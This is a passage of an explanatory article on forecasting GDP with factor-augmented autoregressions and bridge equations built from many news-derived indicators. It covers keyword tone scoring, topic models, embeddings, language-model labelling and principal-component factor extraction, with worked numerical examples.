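# Factor-augmented autoregressions and bridge equations for forecasting with many text-derived indicators

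## The forecasting problem and the two models

Factor-augmented autoregressions and bridge equations are two kinds of linear regression that economists use to forecast series such as gross domestic product (GDP), consumption and inflation. A factor-augmented autoregression forecasts the target from its own past values and a few common factors that summarize many indicators. A bridge equation links a quarterly target to monthly or daily indicators. Central banks have long used both with official statistics and business surveys. More recently, researchers have applied them to news.

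Forecasting from hundreds of series is a fairly new statistical practice. Stock and Watson (2006), in *Forecasting with Many Predictors*, recount that time-series forecasts historically used only a handful of predictors, while anyone who wanted to use many relied on judgement or large structural models of the economy. Text adds even more candidate predictors. A computer can turn an archive of news articles into text indicators, which are time series such as the average tone of news about jobs or the share of news about oil. It can produce hundreds of these in an afternoon, while GDP still has only four observations a year.

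### Six weeks before the first figure

Suppose a forecaster wants to know, on 17 December 2026, how fast the US economy is growing in the fourth quarter. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, plans to publish its first estimate six weeks later, on 28 January 2027, according to BEA's *Release Schedule*. The forecaster has 100 quarters of past GDP growth, from the fourth quarter of 2001 to the third quarter of 2026, and 200 text indicators that cover the same period and continue through 16 December.

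A nowcast is an estimate of the current quarter made before the official figure is published. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, trace the word to meteorology and extend it to the very near future and the very recent past, so an estimate of fourth-quarter growth made in mid-January still counts. The forecast horizon is the distance to the period being forecast, and authors measure it from different starting points. Burri (2023), in *Do daily lead texts help nowcasting GDP growth?*, gives the current quarter a horizon of zero and the next quarter a horizon of one. Others count from the last published figure, which makes the same nowcast a one-step-ahead forecast.

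The publication lag is the time between the end of a period and the first official figure for it. For US GDP it is normally about four weeks. In the euro area, the statistical office publishes "flash" estimates after around 30 and 45 days and fuller ones after around 65 and 110 days (Eurostat, *GDP up by 0.1% in both the euro area and the EU*, 2026). Lags can also lengthen without much warning. After a government shutdown, BEA cancelled the estimate of third-quarter growth due on 30 October 2025 and moved the first figure to 23 December, twelve weeks after the quarter ended (BEA, *Announcements*, 2026).

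The first GDP figure is also subject to revision. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of annualised growth for that quarter from 3.4% in the October release to 4.3% in the November one. Estimated second-quarter growth was 1.5% in two successive releases and 2.2% in the third. Forecasters call a dataset as it stood on a given date a vintage, and they must choose which vintage of GDP to predict.

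Some monthly information arrives sooner. Economists divide it into hard data, which are official statistics on activity such as output, employment and sales, and survey data, which come from questionnaires to firms or households. Hard data are closer to what GDP measures, but they are published later. Euro-area industrial production came out about six weeks after the month it covered, whereas survey results were available right at the end of the month (Barhoumi, Benk and colleagues, 2008, *Short-term forecasting of GDP using large monthly datasets*). On 17 December, the US forecaster has no trade figures for November, because BEA releases them on 7 January. The dataset therefore has a ragged edge, meaning that its columns end at different dates. Some end in October, others end in November, and the text indicators run to the day before the forecast.

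### What text offers, and what it costs

Text-derived indicators are attractive because they are available quickly. Burri built indicators from the titles and opening lines of articles in three Swiss newspapers and could usually update them with a one-day delay. News text also rarely changes after publication, so the indicators avoid most of the revisions that affect GDP. The same archive provided indicators for recession, the labour market, financial markets, government, investment, inflation and the general economy, with separate versions for Switzerland and for foreign countries. It went back to 2000, further than many other daily or weekly sources, but 22 years of newspapers cover only 88 quarters.

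However, daily text indicators are noisy. An indicator can jump because an editor ran a feature on bankruptcies that week, even if the economy hasn't changed. Vocabulary also changes over time. A word list from 2005 may lack "lockdown", which someone compiling a list in 2021 may include because they had lived through the pandemic.

Researchers also have to make choices, many of which have no right answer, so two competent people working from the same newspapers will end up with different series. Burri scored the ten words on either side of each keyword and smoothed the result over ten days, but noted that comparable studies smooth over sixty days or more. More smoothing reduces noise but delays the signal. Keywords also need care, because a search for "spi", the Swiss share index, picks up "spillovers" unless the researcher excludes it.

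### The benchmark: GDP's own past

The simplest serious forecast uses no indicators at all. An autoregression (AR) predicts a series from its own past values. With one past value, it is

$$y_{t+1} = a + b\,y_t + e_{t+1}$$

where $y_t$ is growth in the latest known quarter, $y_{t+1}$ is growth in the quarter after it, $a$ and $b$ are numbers estimated from history, and $e_{t+1}$ is whatever the equation misses. Suppose that $a$ is 1.5 and $b$ is 0.3. Third-quarter growth of 4.3% then gives a fourth-quarter forecast of 1.5 + 0.3 × 4.3, or about 2.8%. With the October vintage, the same equation would have given 2.5%.

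Barhoumi and colleagues use this one-lag version as a benchmark for GDP. It needs only the GDP series and runs in seconds. If forecasts that use text are no more accurate than this benchmark, forecasters have little reason to collect the text for the sake of accuracy.

### Why not put all 200 indicators in one regression?

The natural next step is to add each indicator to the equation with its own coefficient and estimate all the coefficients by ordinary least squares. This method chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors over past quarters.

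A regression of growth on 200 indicators over 100 quarters has 201 unknowns (200 coefficients and a constant) but only 100 equations. Infinitely many sets of coefficients therefore reproduce all 100 past growth rates exactly, and they imply different forecasts for the fourth quarter. Boivin and Ng (2003), in *Are More Data Always Better for Factor Analysis?*, describe the forecast as "not even feasible" when the number of series N exceeds the number of periods T.

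Dropping indicators until N is below T makes the calculation possible, but the forecasts can still be terrible. For an idealised case, Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give the exact cost. If the predictors are independent and normally distributed, and a regression uses $p$ of them on $n$ observations, its expected squared error on new data is

$$\text{unexplained variance} \times \left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

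The unexplained variance is the error that would remain if the forecaster knew the true coefficients of the $p$ predictors. The bracket is the penalty for estimating them. The table shows this penalty for 100 observations. Its last column, which follows from the same formula, gives the share of the unexplained variance that one more predictor must explain to lower the expected error.

| Predictors in the regression | Squared error, as a multiple of the error with known coefficients | Share the next predictor must explain |
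|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.0% |
| 80 | 5.2 | 5.3% |
| 90 | 11 | 11% |

With 99 predictors the expected forecast error is infinite, even though the fit to past data improves with each predictor added. A regression with a constant and 99 unrelated series, such as the quarterly average temperatures of 99 towns, would fit 100 quarters of GDP growth perfectly. Each added coefficient lets the regression fit more of the chance patterns in the sample, which do not recur in later quarters.

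Neither text indicators nor quarters of GDP growth are independent, so the multiples are only a guide to size. Correlation among predictors is a separate problem, which Carrasco and Rossi (2016) list in *In-sample inference and forecasting in misspecified factor models* alongside the growing variance and irrelevant series. If the tone of news about jobs and the tone of news about wages nearly always move together, past data provide little evidence about which of them matters. Least squares may give one a coefficient of +9 and the other −8. The two errors roughly cancel as long as the series move together, but the forecast can go badly wrong in a quarter when they diverge.

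Regression coefficients can still be estimated when N exceeds T if the user adds a rule for choosing among the perfect fits. The usual rule picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares. Belkin and colleagues show that the prediction error falls again as the number of predictors grows beyond the number of observations. If the signals are strong enough, the error can end up lower than with any smaller number of predictors. With 200 predictors and 100 observations, their formula implies that this method beats a forecast that ignores the predictors only if the predictors, with their true coefficients, would explain more than about two thirds of the variation in the target.

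### The factor-augmented autoregression

Wang, Zhu and Yu (2020), in *Variable Selection in Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, distinguish two ways out: select a few predictors and discard the rest, or compress them all. A factor-augmented autoregression compresses. Its premise is that the indicators move together because a few unobserved series, the factors, drive many of them at once. When a recession approaches, the tone of news about jobs, banks, exports and house prices tends to darken together, and a suitably weighted average of the 200 indicators picks up that shared movement while much of the noise in each one averages out. The forecaster adds the average to the autoregression:

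$$y_{t+h} = a + b\,y_t + c\,F_t + e_{t+h}$$

Here $F_t$ is the estimated factor and $h$ is the horizon, counted from the last known quarter. Economists also call this model a diffusion-index forecast. It lets a forecaster use many indicators when the history is short.

The regression now has two predictors instead of more than 200. With 100 quarters of data, the penalty for estimating two coefficients is about 2% under the formula of Belkin and colleagues. The 200 weights inside the factor do not add to this penalty in the same way, because the forecaster computes them from the indicators without using GDP.

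Wang and colleagues point out that, because of that separation, the factors are the same whatever the forecaster wants to predict. They can therefore miss a movement confined to a few indicators, even if that movement is what matters for inflation, for example. Boivin and Ng add that the factors are themselves estimates. Adding the true factors to the autoregression would in principle do no harm, but adding estimated factors could.

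### The bridge equation

A factor does not solve the timing problem. The latest known quarter in the equation above is the third, so $F_t$ summarises the news from July to September and leaves out the eleven weeks of newspapers published since 1 October.

A bridge equation puts them to work. The forecaster averages the daily or monthly indicator over each quarter and regresses GDP growth on the average for the *same* quarter:

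$$y_q = a + b\,\bar{x}_q + e_q$$

where $\bar{x}_q$ is the indicator's average over quarter $q$. The equation is for turning indicators that arrive during a quarter into an estimate of that quarter's GDP. Baffigi, Golinelli and Parigi, in *Real-time GDP forecasting in the euro area*, turned to such models because euro-area GDP figures came out with a significant delay. On 17 December the fourth quarter still has two weeks to run, so the forecaster first predicts the missing days of the indicator, typically from its own past, and then takes the average.

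A traditional bridge equation has room for only a few indicators, for all the reasons that defeat the regression on 200. One common remedy is to fit a separate equation for each indicator and average the forecasts. The alternative, which Barhoumi and colleagues call bridging with factors, joins the two models. The forecaster extracts a factor from the daily or monthly indicators, averages it over the quarter and uses it in place of the single indicator:

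$$y_q = a + c\,\bar{F}_q + e_q$$

Burri does this with text, reducing the Swiss news indicators to one daily factor and entering its quarterly average in a bridge equation. A forecaster can also add last quarter's growth, which makes the equation a factor-augmented autoregression with up-to-date news. This combination is the natural place to start for the forecaster of 17 December, who has too many indicators and a quarter still in progress.

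### Testing on quarters the model has not seen

Since a regression on 99 town temperatures can fit the past perfectly, a good fit is no evidence that a model will forecast well. Forecasters therefore test out of sample. They might estimate the model on the first 60 quarters, forecast the 61st and record the error, then add that quarter to the data, estimate again and forecast the 62nd. After 40 steps they have 40 errors, each for a quarter that was not yet in the estimation data. They do the same with the autoregression and compare the typical size of the errors.

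For a nowcast, the test also has to reproduce the ragged edge. Barhoumi and colleagues made eight monthly forecasts of each quarter's GDP. For the second quarter of 2007, the sequence would begin in January and end on 1 August, shortly before the official figure. For each forecast, they removed the observations that would not yet have been published on that date. Because they had no old vintages, they used revised data throughout, which is why economists call such an exercise "pseudo real-time".

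### The decisions, in order

A forecaster who sets out to build one of these models has to settle the following, roughly in this sequence:

1. What to predict, at which horizon, on which date within the quarter, and whether success means matching the first official figure or a later revision.
2. Which newspapers or other texts to use, and how to turn them into indicators.
3. Which indicators to admit to the panel, the set from which the factors come, and how to put them on a common scale.
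4. How many factors to extract.
5. Which past values of GDP and of the factors to include in the equation.
6. How to average daily or monthly data up to the quarter, and how to fill in the days that have not happened yet.
7. Which quarters to hold back for the test, what information to allow the model on each test date, and which benchmark to compare it with.

The safest approach is to fix all of these choices before looking at any test results. Three word lists, three smoothing windows and four possible numbers of factors already give 36 models, and with only 40 test quarters, the best of them may well beat the autoregression by luck.

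## Turning news text into a panel of indicators

To make text indicators like the 200 that the forecaster of 17 December had, a researcher picks the articles, turns each one into one or more numbers, and combines the numbers by day or month. The resulting panel is a table with one row per period and one column per indicator.

Many newspaper articles have nothing to do with the economy, but their tone can still affect a sentiment indicator. Burri therefore kept only texts that matched a search for economic news, such as those containing both "economy" and "Switzerland". In *Nowcasting GDP using tone-adjusted time-varying layered news topics*, van Dijk and de Winter (2024) kept only articles directly related to economic developments, about 583,000 of the 1.09 million in the archive of the Dutch financial daily *Het Financieele Dagblad*.

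Researchers then clean the text, usually by deleting punctuation, numbers and stop words (common words such as "the" and "is"). Many also reduce words to their stems, so that "effective" and "effect" count as the same word.

### Counting words

Burri's recession indicator is the number of times the German words for "recession" and "crisis" appear in the selected texts each day. Barbaglia, Consoli and Manzan (2022), in *Forecasting with Economic News*, note that such counts measure how much attention the press gives a subject but ignore the tone. "The recession is over" adds as much to the count as "a recession has begun". Even so, Burri's count correlated more strongly with Swiss GDP growth in the same quarter (0.63 in absolute terms) than any of the tone indicators did.

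To measure an article's tone, researchers use a dictionary, meaning a list of positive words and a list of negative ones. They subtract the number of negative words in the article from the number of positive words and divide by the article's length. General-purpose lists can misclassify business terms such as "liability", which is an ordinary word in accounting. Van Dijk and de Winter therefore started from an English list made for financial texts, translated it into Dutch and extended it to 1,672 words and phrases.

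A sentiment score for the whole article still mixes subjects. If an article reports falling unemployment and rising prices, the positive and negative words partly cancel, and the score doesn't measure the tone of the news on either subject.

### Tone near a keyword

Burri's remedy, called keyword-in-context, scores only a keyword and the ten words on either side of it. The score is

$$S = \frac{P - N}{W}$$

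where $P$ is the number of positive words in this window, $N$ the number of negative words and $W$ the number of all words.

Burri's worked example is a text from the newspaper *Finanz und Wirtschaft* of 6 March 2020. The coronavirus was hitting the Swiss economy with full force, economists expected a weak second quarter, and consumption, tourism and the export industry were already suffering. The text matches the keywords for the general economy twice. The window around "economy" has only 14 words, because the keyword comes near the start. It contains one positive and one negative word, so the score is (1 − 1)/14 = 0. The window around the later match has one positive and two negative words among 19, and the score is

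$$S = \frac{1 - 2}{19} \approx -0.05.$$

The day's indicator is the simple average over all matches in all texts. If these two matches were the only ones, it would be about −0.03, a mild reading for a text that contains only bad news. Individual scores are often this crude, so the method depends on averaging many of them. The width of the window seems to matter less, as the results barely changed when Burri also tried five and fifteen words on either side.

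Barbaglia and colleagues used the grammar of a sentence, instead of a fixed window, to find the words that describe a keyword. They applied this method to 6.6 million articles from six US newspapers. In a sentence stating that "the U.S. economy is becoming more vulnerable to the global slowdown", their program links "economy" to "becoming", "vulnerable" and "more". Each word in their dictionary has a score between −1 and 1, which lets "more" strengthen the negative score of "vulnerable". If the program detects a negation, it reverses the sign. This avoids a common error of plain counting, which treats "not weak" as negative.

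Both versions produce series with a clear meaning, such as tone about inflation or tone about jobs. They produce only a few series, and each additional one needs another list of keywords. The US study has six, and Burri's has fourteen, including recession counts and separate domestic and foreign versions.

### Topic shares from latent Dirichlet allocation

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) is a statistical model that produces dozens of indicators without keyword lists. It groups words into topics according to which words occur in the same articles. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each article is a mixture of topics.

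Thorsrud (2016), in *Words are the new numbers*, explains LDA by imagining how an article is written. For each word, the writer draws a topic at random from the article's mixture of topics, then draws a word at random from that topic's list. Journalists don't write this way, but the assumption lets a computer infer the topics from the words in the articles. Thorsrud applied the model to 459,745 articles from the Norwegian business daily *Dagens Næringsliv* to obtain a daily share for each topic.

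1. The researcher chooses the number of topics. Thorsrud used 80.
2. The computer assigns every word in the archive to one of the topics at random.
3. It then goes through the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each. The probability of drawing topic $k$ is proportional to

$$(\text{share of topic } k \text{ in the article}) \times (\text{share of this word in topic } k)$$

where small constants keep either share from being exactly zero.

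4. It repeats this pass thousands of times, until words that tend to appear together have collected in the same topics. The result is a word list for each topic.
5. The researcher freezes the word lists, merges all the articles of one day into a single document, and estimates what share of that document comes from each topic.

The third step can assign the same word to different topics in different articles. Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2020), in *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*, estimated 80 topics from the Dow Jones newswires. The stem "oil" makes up 9.6% of their petroleum topic and 3% of their Middle East topic. Suppose 10% of an article belongs to petroleum and 40% to the Middle East. Multiplying each topic's share of the article by the share of "oil" in that topic gives 0.10 × 0.096 = 0.0096 for petroleum and 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.012 for the Middle East. If these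 were the only candidates, "oil" would go to the Middle East topic with a probability of about 56%, even though it is much more typical of petroleum.

After the last step, each day has 80 shares that add up to one. Ellingsen and colleagues averaged these shares over each month, which turned 22.5 million articles into 80 monthly series from 1985 to 2020.

LDA does not name its topics, so researchers name them from their most probable words, and some topics are easier to name than others. Ellingsen and colleagues called one topic personal finance because its top words include "loan", "save" and "deposit". Another topic's leading stems are "na", "contact", "form", "issuer" and "symbol", which look like the standard wording of a newswire notice. In a third, "pc" has 34% of the probability. Such series probably reflect Dow Jones's formatting more than the US economy, but they enter the panel along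 with the rest.

Choosing the number of topics requires some judgment. Van Dijk and de Winter found the usual statistical tests inconclusive and settled on 64, because with more topics some described single events, and with far fewer they became too broad. LDA needs enough words per article to identify which words tend to occur together. Burri's texts averaged between 16 and 63 words, depending on the source, and two topic models designed for short texts gave significantly worse results than keywords.

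### Multiplying topics by tone

A topic's share of the news doesn't show whether that news is good or bad. News about banks takes up more space in both lending booms and banking crises, so a rising share can precede either strong or weak growth. Van Dijk and de Winter therefore multiplied each article's tone by its topic shares. An article with a tone of −0.04 that is 70% about financial markets and 30% about politics contributes −0.028 to the first topic and −0.012 to the second. They then combined these contributions across each day's articles.

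The resulting series shows which topics the negative tone comes from. As the global financial crisis began in 2008, tone fell only in news about financial markets, and other topics followed much later. At the start of the pandemic in 2020, tone fell in all four of the broadest topics at once.

The multiplication assumes that an article has the same tone throughout. If its paragraphs on markets are negative and those on politics are positive, both topics get the same middling score. Burri gave this as a reason for preferring keywords.

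### Embeddings and a classifier

The methods described so far mostly ignore word order. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Beck, Eckert and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring economic outlook in the news*, used embeddings at the Swiss National Bank to build an indicator from 27 million articles in 159 Swiss outlets. A fairly small network that runs on a single graphics card turned each article into 1,024 numbers.

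To find the economic articles, they trained a second network on articles whose newspaper section they knew. It classified 93% of test articles correctly, and 95% of the articles it marked as economic came from economic sections. Those figures somewhat overstate the filter's accuracy on the full archive, because half of the test articles were economic, while the filter kept only 3.1 million articles, or 11%, of the archive. If its error rates were the same there, roughly two in five of these came from other sections, though some may still have been about the economy, such as a political report on the federal budget.

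The classifier for tone needed examples with known answers. Instead of paying people to label real articles, Beck and colleagues asked a large language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write 128 articles with a clearly positive economic outlook and 128 with a clearly negative one. Their prompts asked for realistic business journalism on subjects such as the stock market, jobs and trade. They computed the embeddings of these synthetic articles and fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers into a probability:

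$$\Pr(\text{positive}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x^{\top} w}}$$

Here $x$ is the article's embedding and $w$ is the vector of estimated weights. There are four times as many weights as examples, so the regression penalizes large weights. In effect, the fitted equation measures how far a real article lies along the line from the average negative example to the average positive one. The indicator for each month combines the probabilities of all the relevant articles in that month.

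Beck and colleagues tested this design with different numbers of synthetic articles. With 32 of each kind, the indicator changed noticeably depending on which articles they used, but beyond about 100 of each it was stable. Short statements they wrote themselves worked less well than full-length articles. Two people also labelled 150 real articles as negative, neutral or positive. They agreed with the classifier 81% of the time on average and with each other 79% of the time. However, the sample came only from the extremes and middle of the score range, which left out the borderline cases where disagreement is most likely.

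The method's appeal is partly practical. Beck and colleagues estimated that having a commercial language model read every article would have cost over $30,000, compared with about $100 for computing their indicator on rented machines. The articles also never have to leave the bank, which matters because publishers' licences often forbid sending them to outside services.

The method yields one series, but a factor model needs many. Beck and colleagues split their series by subject. They trained another classifier, again on the synthetic examples, to recognise the subject of each article, then multiplied the article's score by its subject probabilities. They used the resulting subject series to explain movements in the indicator, such as the effect of US tariffs in April 2025, but these series could also serve as columns in a panel.

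### Labels from a large language model

A language model can also label the articles directly. In *Parsing the pulse*, written for the Bank for International Settlements, Kwon, Park and colleagues (2025) started with about 200,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles. To save money, they first used a small model to discard articles whose headline and opening sentences gave no clear message about growth or inflation. This left 47,000 articles on growth and 28,000 on inflation.

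A second model then labelled each article as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant and recorded the cause. The prompt defined demand drivers as those that push growth and inflation in the same direction, and supply drivers as those that push them in opposite directions. Further questions divided demand into four causes (household and business confidence, fiscal policy, financial conditions and monetary policy) and supply into another four (commodity prices, disruptions, government policy and other causes). With eight causes each for growth and inflation, the scheme could produce up to 16 series.

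None of the other methods separates causes in this way. Kwon and colleagues considered embeddings but rejected them because the task requires following an argument across different parts of an article. However, the labels depend on the wording of the prompt and on one particular model. If the provider withdraws that model, the researcher must either relabel the whole archive or accept a possible break in the series. The labels also may not produce better forecasts.

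### From article scores to a usable series

Whichever method produces the scores, the researcher must either add or average them. Barbaglia and colleagues added up the sentence scores for each day, so their indicators reflect both the tone and the amount of news. Three sentences that each score −0.2 add up to −0.6, while their average is −0.2. Adding makes sense if newspapers write more when something important happens, but it is riskier when the archive itself changes size. In the Swiss archive, the number of relevant articles rose from about 3,000 a month in January 1999 to about 17,000 at the height of the pandemic, so a sum would have grown in size even if the tone had not changed.

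Daily averages are still noisy, so most researchers smooth them with a moving average of the latest days. The table compares Burri's ten-day window with the more usual sixty-day window, assuming for simplicity that the noise on different days is unrelated.

| | Ten-day average | Sixty-day average |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining noise (standard deviation, daily series = 100%) | 32% | 13% |
| Average age of the news in it | 4.5 days | 29.5 days |
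| Share of a sudden, lasting change visible after ten days | 100% | 17% |

In a calm year, the sixty-day moving average is likely to be better because there are few sudden changes for it to miss. In March 2020, it would have shown only a sixth of the collapse after ten days. A forecaster who plans to average the indicator over the quarter has less need for heavy smoothing, since it would mainly mix in news from the previous quarter.

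Some series also drift for reasons unrelated to the business cycle. For example, a newspaper may expand its technology pages over twenty years, which raises the share of technology news. Ellingsen and colleagues show their topic series after subtracting a linear trend. This removes the drift, but also any slow change in the economy that the news reflected.

Finally, the researcher standardises each indicator by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Burri's recession counts reached several dozen a day, while the tone scores stayed mostly between −0.05 and 0.15. Without this step, the first factor would be little more than the recession count, because the usual way of extracting factors gives more weight to series that vary more. In a simulated forecast, the trend, mean and standard deviation must come from data available at the forecast date. Dictionaries, topics and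 language models can also introduce hindsight.

### How text series differ from official ones

Ellingsen and colleagues compared their 80 monthly topic series with FRED-MD, a widely used database of more than 100 monthly US economic indicators. The topic series were less autocorrelated, meaning that one month's value was a weaker predictor of the next month's. They were also far more prone to outliers and tended to be more negatively skewed, so their unusually large moves were more often downward.

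They attribute this to newspapers reporting what is new. Industrial production measures the same thing every month, whereas a topic can fill the front pages for a few weeks and then nearly vanish. The skew is harder to explain, because sudden bursts of coverage should produce large upward moves. A burst in one topic may take space from all the others, so a single big story causes one jump and many drops.

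Low autocorrelation makes it harder to fill in an indicator's missing days from its own past, as a bridge equation requires. Outliers can give a few extreme months too much influence on a factor. Smoothing hides low autocorrelation but doesn't fix it. A sixty-day average taken every thirty days shares half of its days with the previous reading, so even pure noise would show an autocorrelation of about 0.5.

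The two datasets were still related. Topic series correlated most strongly with official data on jobs, housing and the stock market, and only weakly with output, income and retail sales. Ellingsen and colleagues also tested whether past values of one series helped predict another. The average topic helped predict almost 40% of the official series, while each official series helped predict fewer than 20% of the topics.

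### Shares that add up to one

The 80 topic shares add up to one every day, so any 79 of them determine the last. A regression that includes all 80 shares and a constant therefore has no unique set of coefficients, however long the sample. For example, adding 5 to all 80 coefficients and subtracting 5 from the constant leaves every forecast unchanged. Averaging the shares by month, removing a straight-line trend and standardising do not help, because some weighted sum of the series remains constant. The usual remedy is to leave out one topic. Extracting a few factors also avoids the problem, because the redundant combination does not vary and so never becomes a factor.

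The constraint also creates correlations that have nothing to do with the economy. If $K$ shares all have the same variance, the variance of their sum can be zero only if the average correlation between them is

$$\rho = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

Topic shares sum to one, so a rise in one must lower others. If all topics vary equally and are equally correlated, the correlation between any two shares is −0.33 with four topics and a negligible −0.01 with 80. Even with 80 topics, a very large story visibly lowers the other shares. If an election takes up 30% of the newspaper, a topic that normally has 2% falls to about 1.4%, although nothing has happened in its part of the economy.

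Van Dijk and de Winter multiply their series by tone, so the series add up to the newspaper's overall tone rather than to a constant. Because overall tone varies from day to day, all the series can enter a regression together. If the researcher also includes overall tone as an indicator, one of the indicators becomes redundant.

### Errors that the indicators share

Factors help because the noise in individual indicators tends to average out, but indicators from a single archive share some noise that does not. In Burri's example, the two windows overlap, so one misjudged word can distort both scores. The same can happen across indicators when "inflation" and "jobs" appear in one sentence. In the Dutch series, an error in measuring an article's tone affects every topic the article covers. A gap in the archive or a change of editor can shift the whole panel.

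A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each of $N$ indicators has noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the noise in any two of them has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the noise in their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

If 200 indicators have uncorrelated noise, their average has 0.5% of the noise variance of a single indicator. If the noise in each pair of indicators has a correlation of 0.1, the average has 10.5%, about the same as for ten indicators with uncorrelated noise. Adding another 100 indicators from the same archive would reduce this only to 10.3%. Taking 100 indicators from each of two archives whose noise is unrelated would reduce it to 5.5%.

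This is a reason to use several newspapers, as Beck and colleagues did. Kwon and colleagues used only one because its editorial standards and volume of coverage stay more consistent over time. The gain from a second newspaper will be smaller than the calculation implies, since newspapers cover the same events and often print the same agency reports.

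## Reducing the panel to a few factors

A factor model splits each indicator in the panel into a part that comes from the common factors and a part of its own:

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i' F_t + e_{it}$$

Here $x_{it}$ is the standardised value of indicator $i$ in period $t$, and $F_t$ is a short list of factors. The loadings $\lambda_i$ measure how strongly the indicator responds to each factor. The idiosyncratic component $e_{it}$ is the part of the indicator that the factors do not explain. Stacking all N indicators gives the usual compact form,

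$$X_t = \Lambda F_t + e_t$$

where $\Lambda$ is the table of all the loadings. The forecaster sees only $X_t$ and has to estimate everything on the right-hand side.

### What the model assumes

Classical factor analysis requires the idiosyncratic components to be unrelated to one another. Stock and Watson (2002), in *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, call this requirement clearly inappropriate for economic data because, for example, two measures of the money supply can share errors that no economy-wide factor explains. They use an approximate factor model, which allows some such correlation.

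Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, state the conditions formally. Each factor must be pervasive, meaning that its average squared loading does not shrink towards zero as the panel grows. A factor that moves half of all indicators qualifies, but one that moves the same five indicators in a panel of any size does not. The idiosyncratic components must also be weakly correlated. If $\tau_{ij}$ is the covariance between the idiosyncratic components of indicators $i$ and $j$, then

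$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}|\tau_{ij}|$$

has to stay below some fixed number however large N becomes.

Text indicators from one archive can easily violate this condition. If the noise in every pair of indicators has a correlation of 0.1, each indicator's noise correlations with the others add up to about 20 in a panel of 200 and about 200 in a panel of 2,000. Noise this widespread behaves exactly like a factor, so a forecaster can't tell from the panel alone whether the indicators moved because of a recession or because an editor became gloomier.

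Stock and Watson prove that small drifts in the loadings over time do no harm in large samples, as long as the drifts are mostly unrelated across series. Their result does not cover a change that alters many loadings at once, as a switch to a new dictionary halfway through the archive might.

### Principal components

The standard way to estimate the factors is to choose the factors and loadings that leave the smallest average squared residual:

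$$V(k) = \min_{\Lambda, F}\ \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(x_{it} - \lambda_i' F_t\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of factors. The solution is the first $k$ principal components. The first component is the weighted average of the indicators that varies the most, for a given sum of squared weights. Each further component varies the most among the weighted averages that are uncorrelated with those before it. In practice, software computes the correlation matrix of the indicators and takes its eigenvectors as the weights. When N exceeds T, a smaller T × T matrix yields the same factors, so even 2,000 indicators over 300 months take almost no time.

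Suppose that a panel has only three standardised series, the tone of news about jobs, banks and exports, and that each pair has a correlation of 0.5. By symmetry, the first component weights them equally. The variance of their sum is 3 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, so the factor with a variance of one is

$$\hat F_t = \frac{x_{1t} + x_{2t} + x_{3t}}{\sqrt{6}}.$$

Each series has a correlation of 2/√6, or 0.82, with this factor, so the factor explains 67% of each series' variance (the square of the correlation). If this month's readings are −1.2 for jobs, −0.6 for banks and −1.5 for exports, the factor is −3.3/√6 = −1.35, which means that news about the economy is about one and a third standard deviations gloomier than usual.

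The factor's sign is arbitrary because multiplying the factor and all its loadings by −1 leaves the model unchanged. Software may well report +1.35 for the same gloomy month. The sign change doesn't affect the forecast, because the factor's regression coefficient changes sign too, but it can confuse anyone who plots the factor. With several factors, other combinations of them fit the panel equally well, so labels such as "the financial factor" should be read with caution.

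The accuracy of the estimated factor depends on both the number of indicators, N, and the number of periods, T. Bai and Ng show that the average squared gap between the estimated and true factors shrinks in proportion to the smaller of N and T. A forecaster with 300 months of news therefore gains little from adding indicators beyond the first few hundred, even if the noise is unrelated across indicators.

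### Missing values

Principal component analysis requires a complete table. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm fills the gaps by estimating the factors from the current table, then replacing each missing value with the one implied by the factors and loadings. It repeats both steps until the values converge.

Suppose that the exports reading above is missing. The algorithm starts with the series' mean, zero. The factor is then −1.8/√6 = −0.73, and multiplying by the loading of 0.82 gives −0.6 for exports. With that value in place, the next round gives −0.8, then −0.87, and the sequence settles at −0.9. The factor ends up at −1.10. (This holds the loadings fixed, as one gap in a long history barely changes them.)

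Here −0.9 is the average of the other two readings, and it is too extreme. With correlations of 0.5, the best linear prediction of the exports reading is only −0.6, because the other two readings are partly noise. With hundreds of indicators, the noise averages out and this problem mostly disappears.

Gaps in text series may also carry information. The tone around the word "recession" cannot be measured on a day when no article uses the word, and such days are more common in good times. The algorithm fills these gaps as though they occurred by chance. Recording a count of zero or averaging over a longer period is often better.

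### Trends

The series must also be stationary, meaning roughly that their mean and variance stay stable over time. Two unrelated series that both drift upwards will look correlated, and principal components will turn the drift into a factor. Researchers usually deal with this by inspecting each series and deciding whether to use its level or its change. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, object that the right choice is often unclear and that two nearly identical series can be treated differently.

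They instead regress every series on its own values from at least $h$ months earlier and extract factors from the forecast errors. With 50 years of data, they recommend $h = 24$. The long horizon also makes outliers rarer, because a two-year forecast error is the sum of many monthly surprises. In their numerical example, the chance of a value more than four standard deviations from zero falls from 1.4% at a one-month horizon to 0.005% at two years.

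Few digital news archives cover 50 years. For shorter samples, Hamilton and colleagues suggest horizons of twelve months or one month, because two-year errors are so persistent that false factors can reappear. One-month errors should suit most text series, which have little autocorrelation. But using one-month errors does not remove outliers, so the researcher still has to cap extreme readings or check that no single month dominates a factor.

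### How many factors

Adding a factor always reduces the unexplained variance $V(k)$, even if the factor is pure noise. Bai and Ng therefore add a penalty that depends on both dimensions of the panel. One of their preferred criteria is

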